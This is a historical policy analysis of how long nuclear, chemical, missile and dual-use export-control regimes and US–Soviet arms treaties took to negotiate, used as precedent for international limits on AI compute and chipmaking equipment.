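The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required exporters of nuclear material and specialised equipment to insist on safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it did not define the equipment. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, fifteen supplier states began meeting informally in Vienna in 1971 to define it, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. They reached consensus on two memoranda in 1972. Each government then accepted the text in an exchange of notes, and the IAEA published it on 3 September 1974. The bargaining therefore took about a year and the formalities about two more. That may be why Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, dates the agreement to the summer of 1974.

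By then India had tested a nuclear device, on 18 May 1974, using technology that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Zangger list covered only what the treaty covered, and France, a major exporter, had not signed the treaty. US officials wanted a new group that would include France.

*Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) describes nearly nine months of diplomacy before the main nuclear exporters first met. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, approved the project on 2 August 1974 and chose a small, discreet meeting over a large conference. Officials approached Moscow in October, and the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada had accepted by late December. West Germany would come only if France did. French diplomats feared that the group would look like a cartel and that France would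 be outnumbered in it. On 18 April 1975 Kissinger promised their ambassador that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. Seven governments met in London a week later.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group completed its guidelines in November 1975. Strulak, who chaired the group in 1992, dates the first agreed version to early 1976, probably because governments took time to confirm it. The talks had lasted about seven months, after nearly nine months of preparation, so counting from the first formal session leaves out more than half the time it took to complete the guidelines. Eight more countries joined in 1976 and 1977, all fifteen members accepted the text in September 1977, and the IAEA published it in February 1978, some 33 months after the first session.

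The quickly agreed guidelines left out the hardest question, whether exporters should demand full-scope safeguards, which would cover all of a customer's nuclear facilities and not only those that used the imported goods. Canada wanted this requirement, but France refused. The guidelines also omitted most dual-use goods, such as industrial electrical equipment that a weapons programme could also use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), as it became known, did not meet for more than thirteen years after September 1977.

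The Nuclear Suppliers Group revived after the 1991 Gulf War exposed how much Iraq's secret weapons programme had bought from members' companies. The group reconvened in The Hague in March 1991 and set up a working group on dual-use goods. On 3 April 1992, after what its *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) called "a year of intensive negotiations", 27 countries adopted a list of some 65 items, by Strulak's count. They also adopted full-scope safeguards, which France could now accept because it was joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A British minister told parliament in July that governments intended to apply the dual-use controls by the end of the year (Hansard, 1992). The controls took effect on 1 January 1993.

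The second negotiation took 13 months to reach a deal and 22 to take effect. But it completed the negotiation that began in London in 1975, and counting from then, working controls took 212 months.

### The chemical and missile regimes

The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, was the quickest to organise because members already had national controls. Early in 1984 United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, made partly from chemicals bought through legitimate trade. Several governments then required export licences for certain chemicals, but their rules differed and, according to the group's own history, buyers soon tried to exploit the differences. In April 1985 Australia proposed a meeting, which fifteen countries held in Brussels that June.

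All the participants had independently introduced their own controls before the Australia Group first met in Brussels, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*. Coordination usually comes before national law, but here it came after, so the participants only had to agree to keep meeting. The group has worked on harmonising the details ever since, and it began covering biological weapons in 1990. By July 2025 it had 42 countries and the European Union as members, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *40th anniversary of the Australia Group* (2025). A supplier agreement on chips could form almost as fast if the main producers first adopted similar rules of their own.

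The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) took longer. It began with a directive that President Reagan signed on 30 November 1982, the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982). American concern had already grown as countries such as India and South Korea tested rockets, and an American task force had studied the problem in 1981. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, traces what followed. The United States talked first with Britain, and then brought in France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan. The seven held their first joint meeting in June 1983 and reached consensus 21 months later, in March 1985.

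The governments then waited two more years to announce the regime. France held up the announcement by demanding concessions from the United States that were unrelated to the missile guidelines. They concerned the Treaty of Rarotonga, which created a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, where France was testing its weapons. The governments formally established the regime through an exchange of notes on 16 April 1987, 46 months after the first joint meeting. But they had agreed in 1985 to apply the restrictions immediately, so the announcement came two years after actual restraint began.

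The seven chose a threshold that has stayed useful longer than those for computers. The guidelines set the strictest controls for missiles able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. Ozga explains that a new nuclear state's first warheads would probably be heavy, and that 300 kilometres matched the distances in most regions where a nuclear missile might be used. Neither fact changes when engineers build better rockets. A compute threshold has no similar basis, because nobody has identified an amount of processing power at which an AI system becomes dangerous. Members still had to extend the missile guidelines in January 1993 to cover missiles of any size that a buyer intended for weapons of mass destruction, since chemical and biological warheads fit on smaller rockets.

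### Why these regimes formed quickly

The NSG and the MTCR each had seven founding members, and the October 1949 meeting that led to CoCom had six participants. Washington kept the groups small on purpose and enlarged them only once it had a text. Using British archives, Stewart (2025) found in *Finally a functional regime* that American officials in 1975 favoured adding the Netherlands to the nuclear group but worried that newcomers would restart the discussions unless the guidelines came out first. Their caution is consistent with Moser and Rose's estimate that each extra party slows trade talks.

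The founders usually worked from an American draft. The MTCR's restrictions were virtually identical to existing US rules, according to Ozga, and the nuclear talks started from a five-point American paper. A draft by the dominant supplier saves time if the others broadly share its aims. Britain and France, however, did not want an embargo on the American scale and wrote their own shorter list for CoCom.

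None of the regimes needed a vote in a legislature. West German officials told OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, because parliaments would have to debate the embargo in public and France would not agree to acknowledge it. Governments could also keep their commitments vague. On the day the MTCR became public, the U.S. government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987) announced what the United States itself would do, while France, Italy and West Germany issued no formal statement.

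National discretion made it easier for governments to agree, because a government that can interpret a rule for itself has less reason to fight over the wording. The NSG still takes no collective decisions on licences, as its members explain in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). CoCom was stricter, because its members examined individual exceptions together, but a member could still go ahead with a refused sale by declaring a national interest, which happened about a dozen times in thirty years.

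American leverage mattered most at the start. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's whole trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. Washington later threatened, through the Battle Act, to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but it never did so. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, yet CoCom survived for almost four more decades because members had come to find it useful for their own reasons. Japan, for example, could point to the CoCom list when China or the Soviet Union pressed it to sell something sensitive. If that holds for chips, Washington's ability to restrict foreign companies' sales could help found a regime faster, but members would need their own reasons to keep it going.

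Several of the groups formed in response to a shock. India's nuclear test led to the London talks, and Iraq's use of chemical weapons led to the Australia Group. Attempts to revive the NSG in the mid-1980s failed, but after the Gulf War members agreed on a dual-use list in about a year. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, said that officials had already known of the problem and that the war supplied the political support. Preparation seems to have determined how fast governments could act once they had that support.

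These cases share a flaw with the trade statistics, because they include only regimes that succeeded. Stewart describes a failed attempt in the 1960s, when the United States convened a Western Suppliers Group after India sought a nuclear power reactor. Its members reached some common understanding but did not coordinate controls, because France insisted on deciding case by case. France's position was still an obstacle in 1974, and overcoming it took a nuclear test and a promise of consensus. The few months of successful talks in London came after roughly a decade in which the main suppliers had no common policy.

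### What the speed cost

Pakistan's nuclear programme shows why the NSG's omissions mattered. To enrich uranium, Pakistan needed inverters, devices that supply electric motors with current at a chosen frequency. Factories use ordinary inverters, but a few types reach frequencies high enough to drive enrichment centrifuges. Stewart reports that Britain learned as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy them. No international list covered them, and after 1977 no supplier group that could have added them was meeting.

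Britain decided to control exports of inverters in 1978 and then wrote to other manufacturing countries, beginning with the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Britain tried again in 1981 through the Zangger Committee, but the results were limited because the committee's mandate covered only equipment specially designed for nuclear use. Some governments adopted controls on dual-use goods during the 1980s, but buyers could turn to countries that had not.

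Strulak blames the long pause on suppliers that had a commercial interest in keeping the 1977 conditions. Stewart puts more weight on France's refusal of full-scope safeguards and on the Carter administration's decision to pursue its main worry, the reprocessing of nuclear fuel, in another forum. These explanations are compatible, since France's position protected its exports as well as its independence. The promise of consensus that brought France to London in 1975 also let it block rules it would not accept. American diplomats knew this when they made the promise, but they thought a weak regime with France was better than a strong one without it.

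Missile technology also got past the MTCR's controls. In the autumn of 1987, a few months after the regime was announced, American and British officials said that an Italian company, SNIA-BPD, was supplying technology for Argentina's Condor II missile. The United States stopped selling American technology to the company until Italy dealt with the matter, and in July 1989 Italian authorities charged nine former employees. That same month the State Department protested at a French plan to transfer rocket-engine technology to Brazil, which France said the rules allowed. The regime had no procedure for settling the dispute. The United States passed its own sanctions law in 1990. Ozga says the government had invoked it six times by early 1994, but only against countries outside the regime.

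The controls still had effects. Ozga credits the MTCR with helping to end Condor II and two Brazilian missile projects and with delaying India's programme. In the regime's first 29 months, the United States refused 29 export licences on missile grounds, and the other members reported 13 refusals. The commerce department similarly concluded in 1955 that CoCom had slowed the Soviet military build-up without preventing it. A supplier agreement on compute would probably also cause delays, and its value would depend on how long a delay governments needed.

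Vann Van Diepen, who led US work on the MTCR from 1991 to 2006, argues in the foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995) that new arms-control arrangements in the near future are much more likely to be voluntary groups of this kind than treaties. If he is right, it is worth planning for weak enforcement from the start. Members could agree at the founding on how often they will meet, how they will add items and what happens after a leak, which the NSG settled only in 1992.

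### Wassenaar and the consensus rule

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members decided in late 1993 to replace it with a broader group that would include Russia, and they closed it on 31 March 1994. In December 1995, governments meeting at Wassenaar, in the Netherlands, agreed on a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including electronics and computers. Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)* dates the Wassenaar Arrangement's establishment to 12 July 1996. The deal came about 21 months after CoCom closed, and the arrangement took effect after about 27. Members kept most of the old controls in national law in the meantime, so negotiators started with an existing list that members were used to applying. They still needed almost two years to reach a deal.

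Much of the bargaining was over how tightly to bind the members. Under CoCom one government could veto another's sale, while under Wassenaar each government decides for itself and reports certain sales and refusals to the others.

The group updates its lists once a year. Governments propose changes, their technical experts review them in a series of meetings, and a plenary session, normally in December, adopts those that nobody opposes. Each member then amends its own regulations, some within weeks and others much later. A proposal to control a new type of chip can therefore take well over a year to reach every member's law, even if no one objects. That is slightly less than the 15 months in which the supercomputer limits doubled, or more if several members are slow.

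The Wassenaar Arrangement needs consensus to add items to its control lists, and members have often objected to additions since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia, a main target of the other members' own export controls, is itself a member and can block any addition. Removing it would presumably take consensus as well. Proposals on advanced technology have stalled, so some members have adopted them through their own laws. For the same reason, governments have made the main controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment outside Wassenaar.

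Consensus had not always been so obstructive. CoCom's fifteen members decided by unanimity, and the Commerce Department described how American diplomats would isolate a lone objector until the other members had persuaded it. That approach works when the objector is an ally with a commercial complaint. The Soviet Union belonged to the NSG from its first London meeting and helped write its rules during the Cold War, because both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. A rival can be a useful member if the controls are aimed at someone else, but an agreement that restricts sales to China would lose that advantage if China, or a government close to it, held a veto.

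### The regimes on the three clocks

The table below measures time from the opening of talks. Because members changed their laws on different dates, the figures for entry into force run until governments approved common lists, formally committed themselves or put the rules into effect. The last column is a judgement of when a known gap closed or how long a leak persisted.

| Regime | Trigger | Talks opened | To deal | To force | To working controls |
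|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Early Cold War | August 1948 | 15 months | 20 months | More than 6 years |
| Zangger Committee | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1971 | About 1 year | About 3 years | Left gaps that the NSG later filled |
| NSG, first guidelines | Indian test, May 1974 | April 1975 | 7 months | 33 months | Almost 18 years |
| NSG, dual-use list | Iraq's nuclear programme | March 1991 | 13 months | 22 months | No clear date |
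| Australia Group | Iraq's chemical weapons, 1984 | June 1985 | Same meeting | National controls came first | No clear date |
| MTCR | Missile tests and purchases from the late 1970s | June 1983 | 21 months | 46 months, with early application from month 21 | More than 6 years |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | End of the Cold War | March 1994 | 21 months | 27 months | List updates hampered since 2022 |

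## How long did arms-control and safety treaties between rivals take?

A mutual-limits agreement on compute would restrict its own members, whereas export-control regimes mostly restrict outsiders. Its closest precedents are therefore the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, limited their own weapons or agreed on inspections. The table gives the dates for six of them, using signature as the date of the deal because governments usually signed within days or weeks of settling the text.

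| Treaty | Talks opened | Signed | In force | Time to signature | Time to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 57 months | 59 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 35 months | 55 months |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 30 months | 35 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 13 years | About 17 years |
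| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 72 months | 78 months |
| New START | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | Just under 12 months | 21 months |

Like the trade statistics, this list overrepresents agreements that succeeded. It omits SALT II, for example, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never brought into force. The number of parties explains little of the variation in negotiating time. The INF Treaty and New START each had two parties, but the INF Treaty took six times as long.

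### How inspections held up the test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took almost five years to agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They first sought a ban on all tests, but the talks stalled over how to check for underground ones. Their negotiators wrote the narrower treaty in ten days in Moscow in July 1963.

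Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, use declassified American records to trace the deadlock in the test-ban talks. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. Moscow regarded inspectors as spies and wanted what amounted to a veto over inspections. It had some grounds for suspicion, because President Eisenhower hoped that inspectors would open up Soviet society. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

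The Americans then produced new data suggesting, wrongly, that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Even so, by the spring of 1960 the two sides' leaders had only two large questions left to settle: how many inspections to allow and how long to suspend small underground tests. A summit in Paris that May might have settled both, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the summit collapsed.

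The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over the number of inspections. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, while the United States wanted 20. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. Between those dates, Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks after 353 meetings. The gap had shrunk from 17 inspections to four or five, but it still blocked a treaty.

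The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager for a deal, but it did not solve the inspection problem. They avoided that problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban, so that each side could check the other from outside its borders. According to the U.S. State Department, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections on 15 July 1963. The American and British envoys stated for the record that they would have preferred a full ban, then moved on to the partial one.

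The United States had raised the idea of a partial test ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the ten days in Moscow were spent writing down an old proposal after everyone had given up on the better option of a comprehensive ban. By then Khrushchev also had another motive, because his quarrel with China was growing and the treaty would isolate Beijing, which intended to test nuclear weapons.

Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, argue that the partial ban took away much of the public pressure for a complete one by ending the most visible tests. They also note that President Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, which continued for three more decades. Governments finished a comprehensive treaty only in 1996, and it has never entered into force. A compute agreement covering only what each side can observe for itself,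 such as the construction of very large data centres, might likewise come quickly and then remove the urgency behind anything stricter.

### Inspecting civilian industry

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had to deal with reactors that generate electricity but can also produce material for bombs. Ireland proposed such a treaty at the United Nations in 1959. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), the United States could not make progress on a treaty until it gave up its plan for a Multilateral Force, a shared NATO nuclear force that Moscow feared would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. That plan was fading by August 1965, when the United States submitted its first draft. The Soviet Union submitted its own a month later.

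The remaining obstacle was inspection, which set the Americans against their own allies as much as against Moscow. Six Western European countries already had a joint inspectorate, Euratom. West Germany and Italy did not want IAEA inspectors as well, because some might be Soviet citizens, but Moscow insisted on IAEA inspection. The American draft of 1966 left out the inspection article, and the identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union put forward in August 1967 still had no agreed text on inspections.

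Bunn (2006), in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*, recalls how he and three other junior negotiators, two of them Soviet, broke the deadlock over the safeguards article. They had got to know each other on walks in the mountains near Geneva. Without authority to change their governments' positions, they drafted a text that let countries accept IAEA inspection "either individually or together with other states," so that Euratom's inspectors could do the basic work and the IAEA could check it. The Americans then reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. After further changes to suit the NATO allies, the United States and the Soviet Union presented an agreed article in January 1968.

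The argument continued after the first countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italy and West Germany did not sign until 1969, and France stayed out. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, but the Euratom members that had signed put off ratifying it until the IAEA had written detailed inspection rules they could accept, which took until the early 1970s.

The Soviet Union refused inspections even at its own civilian nuclear plants, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted the nuclear powers from inspections. The two superpowers were therefore negotiating over inspections in other countries. An agreement to limit both American and Chinese compute could not work that way, since the main data centres to inspect would be in the United States and China.

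The Chemical Weapons Convention did require all its members to accept inspections, and it took far longer to negotiate. It is probably the closest of the six to an agreement on chips, because private factories that make ordinary chemicals can also make ingredients for nerve gas. Diplomats began work on it in Geneva in 1980. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections of suspect sites with no right of refusal, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. The United States and some allies then became reluctant to let foreign inspectors into their own military and commercial plants. The compromise, known as managed access, lets a site cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the inspection.

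The end of the Cold War removed much of the remaining suspicion, and negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992. More than 100 countries signed it in Paris the following January. It entered into force in April 1997, six months after the 65th country ratified it. The US Senate had approved it only five days earlier.

### Unequal arsenals

How long SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, took to negotiate depends heavily on the starting date. The United States first suggested a freeze on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers in January 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union announced in July 1968 that they would hold talks, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August postponed them indefinitely. Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and ordered a long review of the American position, and the first session opened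 that November. The agreements came 30 months after that session and 100 months after the original proposal.

The two arsenals were hard to compare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in land-based missiles, while the Americans led in bombers and were fitting several warheads to each missile. The two governments also disagreed about which weapons were "strategic". Moscow wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory, which included American bombers in Europe but not Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at America's allies. Moscow also came to prefer a deal on anti-missile defences alone, while Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles too.

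Exchanges between the two leaderships broke the deadlock in May 1971. The two sides agreed on a permanent treaty limiting anti-missile defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The Americans could accept this because the freeze did not limit warheads, in which they led.

Inspection caused less trouble than it had in the test-ban talks, because each side could monitor the other with satellites and other remote means, without access to its territory. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. But delay was harmful here too, as the Soviet force of land-based missiles grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks.

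### Linkage and a change of leader

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The dispute began with the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could reach most Western European capitals. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles carrying 572 American warheads in Europe and to offer talks at the same time. When the talks opened in November 1981, the United States proposed that both sides give up all such missiles, which most analysts thought had no chance of being accepted.

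*The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) identifies four disputes that blocked progress in the talks. Moscow wanted to include aircraft, to limit only the missiles in Europe, and to count British and French nuclear weapons on the American side. The two sides also disagreed about the range of one of the new American missiles. In mid-1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, discussed a compromise during a walk in the woods, but Moscow did not support it and the Pentagon opposed it. The Soviet delegation left the talks in November 1983, as the first Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany.

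The talks restarted in March 1985 after a gap of about 15 months, now tied to two others, on long-range weapons and on missile defence. Moscow hoped to use this link to stop President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader that month, wanted to spend less on the military. In October 1985 he dropped the demand to count British and French weapons. At the Reykjavik summit a year later he accepted the removal of these missiles from Europe but again tied the deal to missile defence. The deal was finally separated from missile defence on 28 February 1987, according to an American negotiator's recollections published by ADST (2016), an American oral-history project. That summer the Soviet Union offered a deal to eliminate the missiles worldwide. In September the two foreign ministers set a December summit for the signing, and their negotiators worked almost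 around the clock for two months to finish.

The final treaty was close to the American opening offer, so little of the six years went into designing a compromise. Bohlen and colleagues report that most analysts thought Moscow was at first waiting for European protesters to stop the NATO deployment. This fits Fearon's argument that governments hold out when they expect their position to improve. The relative importance of the deployment and Gorbachev is harder to judge, because American missiles were already in Europe when he took office.

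If officials in Beijing or Washington also wait for the other side's chip policy to fail, how long the talks take will depend mostly on when one government changes its mind, and that may require a new leader.

### Why New START took under a year

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Negotiations were quick, largely because it replaced an existing treaty. The two powers had negotiated the original START treaty through the 1980s and signed it in 1991, and it was due to expire on 5 December 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016), New START reused many of the original's definitions, counting rules and inspection methods in simpler form. Some of those methods date back to the INF Treaty.

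Presidents Obama and Medvedev also kept the agenda narrow. Their joint statement of April 2009 left out missile defence, short-range nuclear weapons and stored warheads. By July they had agreed that the warhead limit would fall between 1,500 and 1,675, but they still had a wide range to settle for missiles and bombers, from 500 to 1,100. They could not keep missile defence out entirely, but according to the U.S. Department of Defense, the two governments put their differing views into separate statements with no legal force.

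Even with these advantages, they missed the expiry date by four months. The Senate held more than 20 hearings before approving the treaty by 71 votes to 26, and the treaty took effect ten months after it was signed. It allowed extensions of at most five years, and the parties used all five in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

The time it took to negotiate New START is therefore a better guide to a second compute agreement between the United States and China than to a first.

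### Agreements after accidents

People who expect a quick agreement on AI often point to Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later governments adopted two binding conventions. One requires a country to warn others of a nuclear accident whose effects may cross borders, and the other provides for emergency help. The convention on warnings entered into force that October.

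A 2025 study by The Option Space, a publication on AI geopolitics, credits the IAEA with much of this speed. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency's staff included nuclear specialists and lawyers who could draft treaties. If either bloc had called a conference itself, it might have struggled to get the other to attend. For comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months even with fast-track diplomacy, and the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

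The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 produced no treaty, although the IAEA already existed. Almost no radiation escaped, and American regulators could fix the failures themselves. The accident did lead American power companies to set up a body that inspected and compared their plants, and the world's nuclear operators copied it after Chernobyl. The IAEA also began sending teams to review plant safety when governments asked.

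Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer in 1987, 13 years after scientists first warned of the danger. The chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation for ten years. Governments signed only two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but by then the UN Environment Programme had built a framework for talks, and the manufacturer DuPont had switched sides because it saw a profit in substitutes. The protocol also started with modest cuts that governments could tighten later. Countries have since phased out 98 percent of these chemicals compared with 1990.

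The Covid-19 pandemic was a far larger disaster than Chernobyl, but the agreement that followed took much longer to negotiate. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate a treaty in December 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, about 41 months later. The United States is not taking part.

Governments finished the text of the Pandemic Agreement only by postponing its hardest part, an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports that poorer countries want guarantees that they will receive the vaccines developed from pathogens they share, while richer ones want fast and open access to the data. An eighth round of talks in September 2026 ended without consensus. After the ninth, in November, the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to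 finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex, according to the Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. If they meet the target, ratification will start 65 months after they decided to negotiate.

### Does a disaster speed up agreement?

The Option Space concludes that a disaster tends to produce an agreement when five conditions already hold: a capable institution exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and somebody has a solution ready. The table shows how the four events above and the Cuban missile crisis rate against these conditions. The ratings involve some judgement.

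| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | None that mattered | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes | Partial test ban in 9 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Domestic only | No treaty |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Suspected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Protocol in 2 years |
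| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in 5 months |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | In part | Agreement in about 5 years, annex unfinished |

The conditions fit the cases fairly well, but there are as many conditions as cases, so almost any result could be made to fit. The Option Space calls them a rough map. Some seem to matter less than others. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so a strong suspicion was enough. Having the WHO in place did not make the pandemic talks quick, and the test ban needed no institution, perhaps because only three governments had to agree.

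The fast negotiations differed from the slow ones most clearly in having aligned politics and a ready solution. But saying that politics were aligned is almost the same as saying the talks succeeded, and alignment is hard to recognise beforehand. A ready solution is a more useful factor because people can prepare one before anything goes wrong. For example, the partial test ban had been on offer since 1959, and UN officials had spent years preparing for the ozone talks.

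A crisis can also set talks back. The U-2 incident ended the best chance of a test ban in 1960, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed SALT I by more than a year. In both cases one rival had plainly wronged the other, whereas the Cuban crisis frightened both. An AI disaster that each government blamed on the other's companies could resemble the U-2 incident more than Chernobyl. The Option Space predicts that blame will be hard to assign, because the same harm might result from the model itself, how a company deployed it or deliberate misuse. It also notes that AI has no equivalent of the IAEA.

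The Chernobyl conventions were negotiated quickly partly because they only required governments to warn and help each other, with no limits on reactors and no inspections. They are a good precedent for a rule on reporting serious AI accidents, which governments might well agree on within months. The arms-control treaties, which took years, are closer precedents for a cap on compute.

### Which features carry over to chips?

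Some of what made arms control possible also applies to compute. Satellites could count missile launchers, and they can easily spot the largest data centres. Inspectors could also check a sample instead of counting everything. Under New START, each side declared its warheads, and the other could check a missile chosen at random up to ten times a year. Similar sampling could work for data centres, although chips are easier to move and hide than missile silos.

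The number of essential parties is also small. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the United States and China as the two leading AI powers, and notes that American and Soviet scientists helped later treaties by testing verification methods together. Two-party talks still involve other countries. Soviet inspectors needed permission to enter the five NATO countries that hosted American missiles, and the United States signed an agreement with those countries three days after the INF Treaty. American and Chinese companies run data centres abroad, so the host countries would also have to agree to inspections.

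A much bigger difference is that hospitals, banks and schools use AI chips, while missiles like the SS-20 had no civilian use. Of the six treaties, only the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention regulated civilian industry extensively. The NPT had to promise its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, because West Germany and others would not join without that promise. Countries with few chips of their own would probably ask for a similar promise about compute, and the pandemic talks show how long an argument over sharing benefits can last.

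Most AI chips belong to private companies, unlike missiles, which governments own. Those companies would lobby and would have trade secrets to protect from inspectors. The ozone talks are the most hopeful precedent, since DuPont went from opposing limits to supporting them once it could sell a substitute. AI developers have no obvious substitute for compute, though a company might accept limits that bound its rivals equally.

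Of the differences between compute and weapons, fast obsolescence may be the hardest to negotiate around. Arms control had a mild form of this problem, because missiles with several warheads made launcher counts misleading within a few years. Compute changes much faster. American limits on computer exports doubled about every 15 months in the 1990s. At that rate, a limit drafted on the first day of talks would be out of date by a factor of four at signature if the talks took as long as SALT I, and by a factor of almost 28 if they took as long as the INF Treaty.

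## How long did it take to align the United States, Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment?

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment 16 weeks after the United States issued its own controls, and all three had binding rules within 11 months. Of the older export-control regimes, only the Australia Group started faster. But almost four years after the understanding, the three governments still disagree about whether companies may repair machines Chinese factories already own. The US Congress is close to passing a law that would set a deadline for settling the dispute.

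Most of the companies that make essential chipmaking machines are in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon make lithography machines. Japan's Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make most of the tools that deposit thin layers of material on a silicon wafer, etch patterns into those layers and inspect the result.

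### One machine, 2018 to 2019

In 2018 American officials began pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping an EUV lithography machine to a Chinese customer. They could not forbid the sale themselves because the machine contained too little American technology to fall under US law at the time. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X that favours leaving such matters to President Trump. The export licence lapsed in 2019 and ASML never shipped the machine.

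Aligning the three countries took about a year, for one supplier, one type of machine and one buyer. The resulting controls also left a large gap. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that the Dutch did not yet restrict. By exposing each wafer several times, they made advanced chips on these machines, at higher cost and with more defects. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made this way.

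### From the American controls to a three-country understanding

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. American companies needed a licence to supply almost anything to a Chinese factory that made processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer, or memory chips beyond set densities. American citizens and residents also needed permission to help such a factory, so American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers.

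ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell to Chinese factories, so Washington needed its allies to adopt similar controls soon. Otherwise, American companies would lose sales to foreign competitors and Chinese factories would keep buying equipment.

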